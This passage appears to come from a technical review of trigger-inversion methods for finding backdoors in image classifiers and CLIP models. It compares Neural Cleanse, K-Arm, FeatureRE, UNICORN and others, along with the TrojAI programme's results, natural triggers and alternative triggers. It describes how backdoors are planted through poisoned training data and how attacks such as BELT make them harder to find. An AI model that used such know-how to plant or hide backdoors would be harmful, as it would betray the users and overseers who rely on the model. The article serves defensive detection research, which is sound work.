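| 90 | 0 | 0.0 | No |
| 100 | 10 | 0.7 | No |
| 130 | 40 | 2.7 | No, because the mask is large |

A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed the suspicious class. The mean is 85 and the standard deviation is 36, so the mask of 20 is only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. A single extreme value inflates the standard deviation but hardly changes the MAD. With only five values, none can be more than 2 standard deviations from the mean.

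With so few classes, though, the MAD is sensitive to the middle mask sizes, so the score is less stable than it would be with more classes. If the fourth mask were 115 instead of 100, the median distance would rise from 10 to 25 and the index of the smallest mask would fall to 1.9. The program would then classify the network as clean, although nothing about the suspicious class had changed.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square in the bottom right corner covering about 1% of the image. These networks recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognisers released by the inventors of a different attack. In all six, the smallest mask had an anomaly index above 3, while in the matching clean networks it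 stayed below 2. The program identified the correct class every time, but it also flagged 23 uninfected classes in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square.

### Same formula, different purpose

Both methods blend one pattern into many clean images through a mask and penalise the sum of the mask's values. Their other choices differ because Zhao and colleagues want to see what the network has learned, while Wang and colleagues want to determine whether it is safe to use.

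| | Class-wise pattern search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| What the search can change | The mask | The mask and the pattern's colours |
| Source of the colours | A fixed canvas | The optimiser |
| Weight of the L1 penalty | Set by hand, between 0.1 and 0.3 | Adjusted to keep success above 99% |
| Size of the result | Chosen in advance through a cut-off | Whatever the search needs |
| What the researchers measure | How often the pattern works | How small the mask is |
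| Use of the result | Seeing what the network links to a class | Finding and removing a backdoor |

Zhao and colleagues fix the mask's size and measure how often the pattern works, whereas Wang and colleagues measure the mask size needed to reach a set success rate. In Neural Cleanse, a pattern as weak as the 5% one for "frog" would not be acceptable, and the mask would have to grow or its colours change until the pattern worked on 99% of images.

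Optimising the canvas as well as the mask makes the loss essentially the same as that of Neural Cleanse. Zhao and colleagues rejected this option because the ImageNet patterns became unrecognisable. That matters less to a defender, who wants a small pattern that works, recognisable or not. Optimising the colours can also reproduce a yellow or blue trigger that none of the fixed canvases contain. But it can shrink the masks of clean classes too, which narrows the gap in mask size that reveals the backdoor.

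Zhao and colleagues wrote that no existing method could reliably reveal a trigger, and cited Neural Cleanse as one of the attempts. They don't report testing their own method and Neural Cleanse on the same networks, so it is unclear which recovers triggers more accurately.

### How closely the recovered triggers match

Sun and Kolter (2023) write in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* that a recovered trigger should be successful, meaning that it sets off the backdoor, and faithful, meaning that it resembles the trigger the attacker planted. Neural Cleanse easily meets the first requirement. The triggers it recovered worked on more than 97.5% of images in all six networks, slightly better than the planted ones.

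Recovered triggers vary widely in how faithfully they match the planted ones. The table compares the sum of the mask values for the planted and recovered triggers. The last column gives the average activation of the backdoor's most relevant neurons (the top 1% in the second-to-last layer) with the recovered trigger, as a share of their average activation with the planted one.

| Network | Planted size | Recovered size | Recovered as share of planted | Activation as share of planted |
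|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 89% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 89% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 86% |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 74% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 47% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 50% |

For traffic signs, the search recovered nearly the whole 4-by-4 square. For PubFig, the mask's values added up to 171, less than a third of the 576 pixels in the planted 24-by-24 square. The mask may cover more than 171 pixels, because some of its values can be fractions. In all four networks that Wang and colleagues poisoned, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the networks that use colour images, it contained many non-white pixels, although the planted square was white.

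Wang and colleagues give two explanations for these differences. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern may set off the backdoor more effectively. The penalty also removes any pixels of the square that aren't needed to set off the backdoor.

The penalty explains the missing pixels well but not the wrong colours, since it applies only to the mask. One could separate the two effects by painting the recovered pixels white and testing them again. If they still triggered the backdoor, the missing part of the square would be redundant. If they didn't, either the new colours must have been compensating for the missing pixels, or the network had learned something other than a white square.

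The two Trojan networks are a harder case, because the recovered triggers differed from the planted ones in position and appearance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's method, which involves designing each trigger to strongly activate particular neurons and then training the network to link those neurons to the target class. They argue that this has side effects on other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest one it can find.

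The activation figures fit this account. Even in the Trojan networks, the recovered trigger raised the activation of the backdoor neurons to about four to six times its level on clean images. It therefore worked through the same backdoor, but activated those neurons only about half as strongly as the planted trigger did. So a recovered pattern can correctly show that a network has a backdoor and which neurons are involved, but still be misleading about what the attacker's trigger looks like.

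According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), researchers for years put much less emphasis on reconstructing triggers precisely than on finding the backdoored class. Recovered triggers often had little similarity to the originals, even when defenders had identified the right class, but defenders could still use them to repair the model.

Sun and Kolter aimed for resemblance to the planted trigger, and dropped both the mask and its penalty. Their method, SmoothInv, makes 40 copies of a single clean image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the network's predictions. Because the noise disrupts most fine pixel-level patterns, the gradient of the average shows more of the visible features that the network responds to. The method then follows this gradient towards the target class, keeping the total change to the image within a fixed limit.

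On backdoored ImageNet classifiers, the recovered triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time and looked very similar to the planted ones. Because the size limit is the same for every class, a trigger's size can't be used to identify the backdoored class. Sun and Kolter instead test whether a change computed on one image also works on others, which it does for the backdoored class but barely does for the rest. They studied only triggers that cover a small patch, so the result does not extend to changes that affect the whole image.

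### Faster searches and the TrojAI programme

Searching every class separately is slow. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class for YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early and finishing only the most promising ones. For the Trojan networks, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

A backdoor may also affect images from only one class. For example, a trigger may make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. To find such a backdoor, a program must search every pair of source and target classes. With 23 classes, this takes 506 searches, in addition to the 23 for triggers that work on images from any class.

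*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the loss of Neural Cleanse but changes how optimisation rounds are allocated. K-Arm is named after the problem of a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play next. After two short rounds of optimisation for every class or pair, it usually continues with the one whose mask is already small or is shrinking fastest. In 30% of rounds it picks one at random, so it can return to a class that started badly.

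In samples of backdoored models, the true target class had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of cases after the opening rounds, but in about 90% by the end. A program that permanently dropped classes with large early masks would often have discarded the true target.

K-Arm can also screen out unlikely classes before it starts. Poisoned training images contain the trigger alongside ordinary features of their original classes, so the network partly links those features to the target class. The target's score therefore tends to be high even on clean images. On ImageNet models, screening by this score reduced 1,000 candidate classes to 20.

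| Models | Neural Cleanse: accuracy and time per model | K-Arm: accuracy and time per model |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, round 1 | 72%, 624 seconds | 90%, 276 seconds |
| TrojAI, round 2 | Over 30,000 seconds | 89%, 341 seconds |
| ImageNet, triggers that work on all classes | 71%, 221,000 seconds | 100%, 224 seconds |

On ImageNet, choosing the classes round by round reduced the time to 19,000 seconds, and the initial screening reduced it further to 224 seconds. The perfect accuracy on ImageNet comes from only 14 models, seven with a backdoor and seven without, so it is much less certain than the TrojAI results, which cover thousands of models.

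Reese and colleagues published the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, in January 2026. Teams in the programme had to rate how likely each of many unfamiliar models was to contain a backdoor. According to the report, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99%, although the round 1 figures above give 56%. The report also calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is much faster but became less effective on large networks.

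The report scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. In the first four image-classification rounds, the best inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. One team scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds, so success depended heavily on how a team carried out the search.

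Trigger inversion achieved acceptable scores in more than half of all TrojAI rounds, but the report's list of these successes is somewhat generous. It includes perfect scores for reinforcement-learning agents from a method that, according to the report, does not explicitly invert a trigger. AUC also measures how well a method detects backdoored models, not how accurately it recovers the trigger. The programme's results are therefore strong evidence that inversion can reveal a backdoor, but they provide little evidence of how faithfully it reconstructs the trigger.

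### From pixels to features

A pixel mask works well for a sticker or a small square, but no fixed patch can represent a trigger that alters the entire picture, such as a colour filter or a slight warp. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, a different group, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), therefore introduced FeatureRE, which searches inside the network rather than over pixels.

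FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The early part turns an image into features $a$, and the late part, $B$, turns features into a prediction. The method then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(B((1-m) * a + m * t),\, y_t\big)$$

This is the same blend as before, except that $m$ selects features instead of pixels and $t$ holds the feature values that the trigger produces. Goyal and colleagues similarly copied features between bird photographs.

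FeatureRE is based on the observation that a trigger pushes certain features to nearly the same values whatever the picture shows. Suppose a network has three features, and the trigger always sets the third to 8. Triggered images can differ in the other two features, but in feature space they all lie on the plane where the third equals 8. With more features, this surface is called a hyperplane, and FeatureRE searches for it.

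A set of feature values can work as a trigger only if some image can produce it. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network to alter clean images so that their features lie on this surface, while keeping the images close to the originals. Its average accuracy at detecting backdoored models was 93% across four datasets and seven attacks.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea with a transformation $\phi$ that converts an image into some other representation and can be reversed:

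$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m) * \phi(x) + m * t\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the blend in Neural Cleanse. If $\phi$ converts the image into a form in which a colour filter changes only a few values, a small mask can represent the filter. UNICORN learns $\phi$ and its inverse along with the mask and the pattern during the search.

The benefit depends on the kind of trigger. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the triggers recovered by the two methods succeeded at these rates:

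| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| "1977" photo filter | 63.6% | 96.5% |
| Warped image | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour precision | 55.8% | 99.3% |

Neural Cleanse does nearly as well on the patch, where its assumptions hold, but loses at least about a third of its success on the others. UNICORN averaged 95.6% over all the networks and attacks tested.

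So much freedom could easily produce transformations unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore requires the altered image to look similar to the original. It also requires the features that the trigger activates to determine the prediction when combined with the remaining features of other images. Without this second requirement, average success in one test fell from 94% to 65%. For one patch attack, the recovered trigger had the same colour as the planted one and appeared in the same corner, but the researchers caution that recovered triggers need not be identical to planted ones.

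### Models that link images and text

Researchers continue to extend the method to newer kinds of model, such as CLIP. CLIP places images and written descriptions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest description. Users can write any descriptions, so there is no fixed list of classes to search one by one.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) first narrows down which label the backdoor targets. It computes one perturbation that disrupts the model's predictions on many images, then looks for the label whose frequency among the predictions rises most. It reconstructs a trigger for that label using the same blend of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, including the L1 penalty, and uses the trigger to find and retrain the neurons involved. This reduced the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP models, from 98.36% to 0.49%.

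*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines versions of CLIP adapted to a known set of classes, so it can again search class by class. For each class, it computes one faint change to the whole image, at most 4 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, that raises that class's score above every other class's on unrelated, unlabelled pictures. This is trigger inversion in the form of a universal adversarial perturbation. It can point to a suspicious class, but without a mask it doesn't isolate a small set of pixels that a person could compare with the planted trigger.

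## When a recovered pattern is not the planted trigger

In most tests of trigger inversion, the researchers know which networks have a backdoor and what its trigger looks like. Someone who inspects an unfamiliar network has only the recovered pattern. Even if that pattern is small and works almost every time, the network may have no planted backdoor, or it may have one with a different trigger.

### Small, strong patterns in clean networks

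Zhao and colleagues noted that even a clean network may have something like a backdoor, because anyone can use a class-wise pattern as a trigger by pasting it onto a picture. But their patterns covering 1% of the image had almost no effect on clean networks, so a pattern of that size that works would still seem to indicate a planted backdoor.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a counterexample in an ordinary VGG16, an older convolutional network, downloaded from the PyTorch website. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. The patch is a natural trigger, which acts like a planted one although nobody tampered with the training. It measures about 22 by 22 pixels, or 484 in total, slightly fewer than the 502 in Zhao and colleagues' 1% patterns for ImageNet.

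The same study found 315 natural triggers in 56 downloaded models, of which 40 were image classifiers and most of the rest processed text. The triggers were of many kinds, including colour filters and faint changes to the whole image. One kind replaces half of the picture with part of another photograph, so its near-perfect success is unsurprising. Fixed patches are more relevant here. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch for each network succeeded 88% of the time on average, and never less than 75%.

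### Why the two searches disagree

The most obvious difference is that Zhao and colleagues took every pixel from a fixed canvas, while the search that found the VGG16 patch could vary colour as well as position. A patch of 484 pixels has 1,452 colour values to adjust, so it can contain textures that would not appear in any photograph.

Colour is probably not the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also tried optimising the canvas and saw no consistent gain at 5% size. However, they cut the pattern down to size only after the search. The other search includes the size limit in its loss, through the penalty

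$$k\left[\frac{\lVert m \rVert_0}{\beta}\right]^b$$

$\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of pixels in the mask, $\beta$ is the limit on that number, $k$ is the weight of the penalty, and $b$ is greater than 1. If $b$ is 4, a mask at half the limit adds only $k/16$ to the loss, while a mask at twice the limit adds $16k$. The search therefore has to find colours that work within the permitted area, rather than spread a weak effect over the whole picture and lose most of it at the cut-off.

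| | Colours from a fixed canvas | Colours chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Size set by a cut-off afterwards | 1% patterns: no effect on ImageNet | 5% patterns: no consistent gain |
| Size limited during the search | Neither study tried this | 0.9% patch: 93.82% success |

The networks also differed, and the VGG16 figure is for one chosen example, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested 50 classes. Filling in all four cells with the same ResNet-50 and the same classes would show how much each difference matters. For now, a working 1% pattern is evidence of a planted backdoor only if it comes from a fixed canvas, because the same threshold could wrongly flag a clean network when the search can choose the colours.

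### Where natural triggers come from

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* attributes natural triggers mainly to the training data. The researchers took eight CIFAR-10 networks and looked for triggers that worked on three of them at once. Most of these triggers also succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other five, which would be unlikely if they came from a quirk in one network's weights.

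The test is weaker evidence about the data because all eight networks are convolutional and share the same training set, so it can't separate the effects of the data from those of the convolutional architecture. A better test would keep the architecture fixed and remove a suspected cue from the training images.

Architecture and training seem to matter less, but they have some effect. Triggers found on two networks from one family, such as VGG, mostly worked better on other networks in that family than on networks from other families. When the researchers retrained a ResNet-18 with smaller batches, success rates fell by around 20%, though the triggers still worked about half the time or more.

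Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, argue that natural triggers exist where the distance between two classes is unusually small. They measure this distance by how much many images of one class must be changed to make the network assign them to the other. This explanation comes close to restating that a small change works. More informatively, they suggest that networks overfit to simple features such as colour. In one clean ImageNet network, a change that mainly affected colour tones made the network classify 96% of the fish images as birds, and the altered images had tones similar to those of the bird photographs.

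If that is right, a natural trigger can reflect something real in the training data and still be of little use for recognising the class. An experiment in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* supports this. The researchers retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images that carried natural patches but kept their correct labels. A new search then found patches with a success rate of 27%, down from 95% before retraining, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93% to 91%.

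Predictive power is not a reliable measure of what matters to the network. Retraining the network not to respond to a class-wise pattern, then measuring its accuracy on that class, would show whether it depends on that response.

### Natural triggers in the TrojAI programme

Natural triggers can also cause false alarms. Tao and colleagues say that many teams in the TrojAI programme wrongly flagged large numbers of clean models, for example in its second round. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues list "natural Trojans" among their main findings and warn that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from one that somebody has attacked.

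The report's own experiments gave less alarming results. Reese and colleagues first examined clean models that the detectors commonly misclassified. These models tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models, and in one round half of them came from one of the 11 datasets. Neither trend held in every round. An unusual dataset may also have caused detection errors even if the models contained no natural trigger.

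The link with adversarial training is surprising, because *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found that very strong adversarial training made natural patches harder to find. At the highest strength, the patch was too large to count as a trigger, although the network's accuracy also fell from 76% to 56%. Perhaps the TrojAI detectors were reacting to some other effect of adversarial training.

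Reese and colleagues then searched directly for natural triggers by optimising patches on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. On some backdoored models, these small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, but many of them exploited the backdoor. Where the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of the strong patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the researchers removed patches that matched a planted trigger's misclassification, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and no small patch on a sign had a success rate above 80%.

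They also replaced the optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise, or a sign the model did not know. At small sizes, noise and unfamiliar signs almost never worked. Black patches placed on the sign sometimes did, but less often than optimised ones. So the content of a patch matters a great deal, but a flat patch can also have some effect, which is relevant when a pattern comes from a white canvas.

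Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers exist but are weaker than planted ones, and that they did not seem to distort the programme's scores. This is a fair reading of the traffic-sign results, but the VGG16 patch shows that natural triggers are not always weak. Unlike the VGG16 patch, the traffic-sign patches were tested on models with defences against adversarial changes, and each had to be small enough to fit on part of a sign.

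A natural trigger need not be a strange arrangement of pixels, either. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. If a military base has a football pitch, the classifier may call it a school. They propose to measure such a weakness by the change in the error rate when one attribute changes and the true class stays the same:

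$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Z = z, Y = y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid Z = z', Y = y]$$

$M$ is 1 when the classifier makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, $Y$ is the true class, and $Z$ is the attribute. If the classifier mislabels 5% of bases without a pitch and 65% of bases with one, the difference is 0.60. Using the formula to measure the pitch's effect assumes that the attributes are independent. If bases with pitches also tend to be near towns, the difference includes the effect of the town. Comparing the same photographs before and after editing in a pitch would be a cleaner test.

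### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to distinguish planted triggers from other recovered patterns. It checks whether a trigger recovered by a scanner relies on the same internal features that the network normally uses to distinguish the two classes involved.

To find the features that distinguish two sets of images, the method mixes their internal responses using a mask, much as the class-wise search mixes pixels. If $h_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ to an image from one set and $h_i(x')$ is its response to an image from the other, the mixed response is

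$$(1 - M_i)\,h_i(x) + M_i\,h_i(x')$$

*EX-RAY* computes one mask for the trigger's effect and another for the ordinary difference between the classes. In each mask, high values mark the features that distinguish the two sets being compared. If the masks are similar, the method classifies the trigger as natural.

Suppose a network distinguishes airplanes from deer mainly by features for wings and sky. A recovered trigger that makes the network classify deer as airplanes by activating these two features is probably natural. If the trigger instead activates a feature for yellow squares, which real airplanes hardly activate, somebody probably planted it.

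Results for another defence, STRIP, fit this idea. STRIP superimposes a suspect picture on many clean ones and flags it if the prediction barely changes, as tends to happen with a planted trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tested STRIP on natural patches in 20 ImageNet networks, and on 17 of them it missed at least 20% of the altered pictures. The researchers attribute this to natural triggers using ordinary features, which get lost among the features of the superimposed pictures.

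An attacker could exploit this comparison by using part of an ordinary object as the trigger, as some attacks do. The planted trigger might then activate the same features as the real class. A natural trigger could also act through a feature that real members of the class rarely activate. The comparison shows how a trigger works, which is evidence of where it came from but not proof.

*EX-RAY*'s comparison would be just as useful for class-wise patterns in clean networks. If a pattern for "airplane" changes the same internal features as real images of airplanes do, that is much better evidence than a high success rate that the pattern reflects the class.

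### Many patterns can set off the same backdoor

The pattern recovered from a backdoored network may not be the planted trigger. *Isolate Trigger* reports that, on face-recognition data, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead. The proposed explanation is that the network is trained far more on faces than on the trigger, so it responds to them more readily. This is a failure for a defender, but the face might be more informative to someone who wants to know what the network has learned about that person.

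Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give a more general reason to expect mismatches. They argue that many different pixel patterns lead to the same region of the network's feature space, where the network gives everything the target label. They call a pattern an "alternative trigger" if it reaches this region but differs from the planted trigger.

Their argument concerns the features just before the last layer. Adding the planted trigger changes these features, and averaging the change over many images gives a direction $d$, scaled to length 1. The last layer computes the target's raw score by multiplying each feature by a weight. One can split these weights into a part along $d$, of size $v$, and a remainder $\hat{w}$. Any change $\Delta$ in the features then changes the target's score by

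$$v\,(d \cdot \Delta) + \hat{w} \cdot \Delta$$

If $v$ is large and the second term is small, the score depends almost entirely on how far the features move along $d$. If $v$ is 5, moving the features by 2 along $d$ raises the score by about 10, regardless of which pixels caused the movement.

Different pixel patterns can produce nearly the same features in the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the ResNet-18 in these experiments reduces them to 512 features. The network is roughly linear for small changes, so at least 2,560 independent changes to an image leave all the features almost unchanged. This guarantees that slight variants of the trigger will work, but not that a completely different-looking pattern will.

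The argument also assumes that the trigger shifts most images in a similar direction and that the last layer links that direction strongly to the target. Abad and colleagues further assume that most small disturbances, such as image compression, neither disable the trigger nor change the network's ordinary predictions. They say "most" because a small trigger is itself a small disturbance that must change the label.

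They checked the direction on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Moving the features along $d$, without changing the pixels, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. Their main result is that alternative triggers can succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence has reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. But for two of the repair methods they tested on CIFAR-10, alternative triggers succeeded only 63% to 87% of the time, and the original trigger's success rate fell to between 8% and 21%.

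These experiments are less conclusive about patterns than the argument implies. Abad and colleagues computed a separate alternative trigger for every image, and adversarial perturbations computed for single images also work on clean networks, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the perturbation used the backdoor. The researchers cite the movement along $d$ as evidence, but ordinary features of the target class may push in a similar direction. Running the same search on clean networks would show how much of the success depends on the backdoor.

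Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence would be one alternative trigger that works on many images, and they leave finding one for future work. Neural Cleanse may already have found such triggers in the two Trojan face-recognition networks, where its triggers looked different from the planted ones but worked through the same backdoor.

Alternative triggers may be common, but an attacker can make them rarer. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) mentions BELT, an attack that weakens the network's response to near-copies of the trigger while keeping the trigger effective. This makes it hard to accept Abad and colleagues' claim that alternative triggers are inevitable, at least if those triggers have to be reliable and easy to find.

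### Exact and functional recovery

Hwang and Seok distinguish exact recovery, which means finding the planted trigger, from functional recovery, which means finding any trigger that works often enough. For a candidate trigger $z$, let $T_z(X)$ be a random image $X$ from another class with the trigger applied. The candidate's success rate on a network $f$ with target class $t$ is

$$g_f(z) = \Pr[f(T_z(X)) = t]$$

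Functional recovery succeeds if $g_f(z)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. This definition does not depend on the planted trigger, so even a perfect score does not indicate whether the recovered pattern resembles it.

Their main result is about how many times someone must query a network to find a working trigger when they can see only its predicted labels. They construct two families of possible networks, called FAST and SLOW. Each candidate trigger has the same success rate on corresponding networks in the two families, and for each query, any given label comes from the same number of networks in FAST as in SLOW. Yet the number of queries needed is very different:

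| Possible networks | FAST | SLOW | Either family, if the answer is only "target" or "not target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The difference comes from the wrong labels. A well-chosen query can rule out about half of the remaining networks in FAST, but in the worst case each query rules out only one in SLOW. Hwang and Seok trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to behave like the networks in both families, and all 6,048 responses they checked matched the design.

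In this construction each network has exactly one working trigger, so functional and exact recovery are the same. They differ in a variant where each network has two working triggers, which it shares with other networks in the family. With 24 possible networks, the budgets become 3 for FAST and 4 for SLOW. In FAST, the search can stop while two networks are still possible, because one trigger works on both. That trigger is certain to work, even though the search hasn't identified the network.

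The distinction also applies to the class-wise search, although the query counts don't, because the search uses the network's gradients. The success rate behind predictive power is the same quantity as $g_f(z)$, so the search is a form of functional recovery, limited to pixels from one canvas. It often fails by the standard in Hwang and Seok's experiments, where $\tau$ is 0.9. None of Zhao and colleagues' 5% patterns for clean CIFAR-10 networks reaches that threshold, and at 10% only the "automobile" pattern does, with a success rate of about 90%.

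A recovered pattern is most likely to show what a network has learned when the network has a planted backdoor, because the attacker trained it to respond to one specific pattern. If a search can return only part of that pattern, or something that looks different, there is even less reason to trust the exact pixels of patterns recovered for ordinary classes such as "deer" or "teapot", which have no single original.

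One way to test how far the recovered pixels can be trusted is to run the class-wise search on a backdoored network with the mask held at zero where the planted trigger was. Some canvases should contain the trigger's colours and shapes in other places. If the search found another 1% pattern that worked on most images, and a clean network did not respond to it, the backdoor would have at least two universal triggers. If repeated searches found nothing, the original match would be better evidence that the network had learned that pattern in that place.
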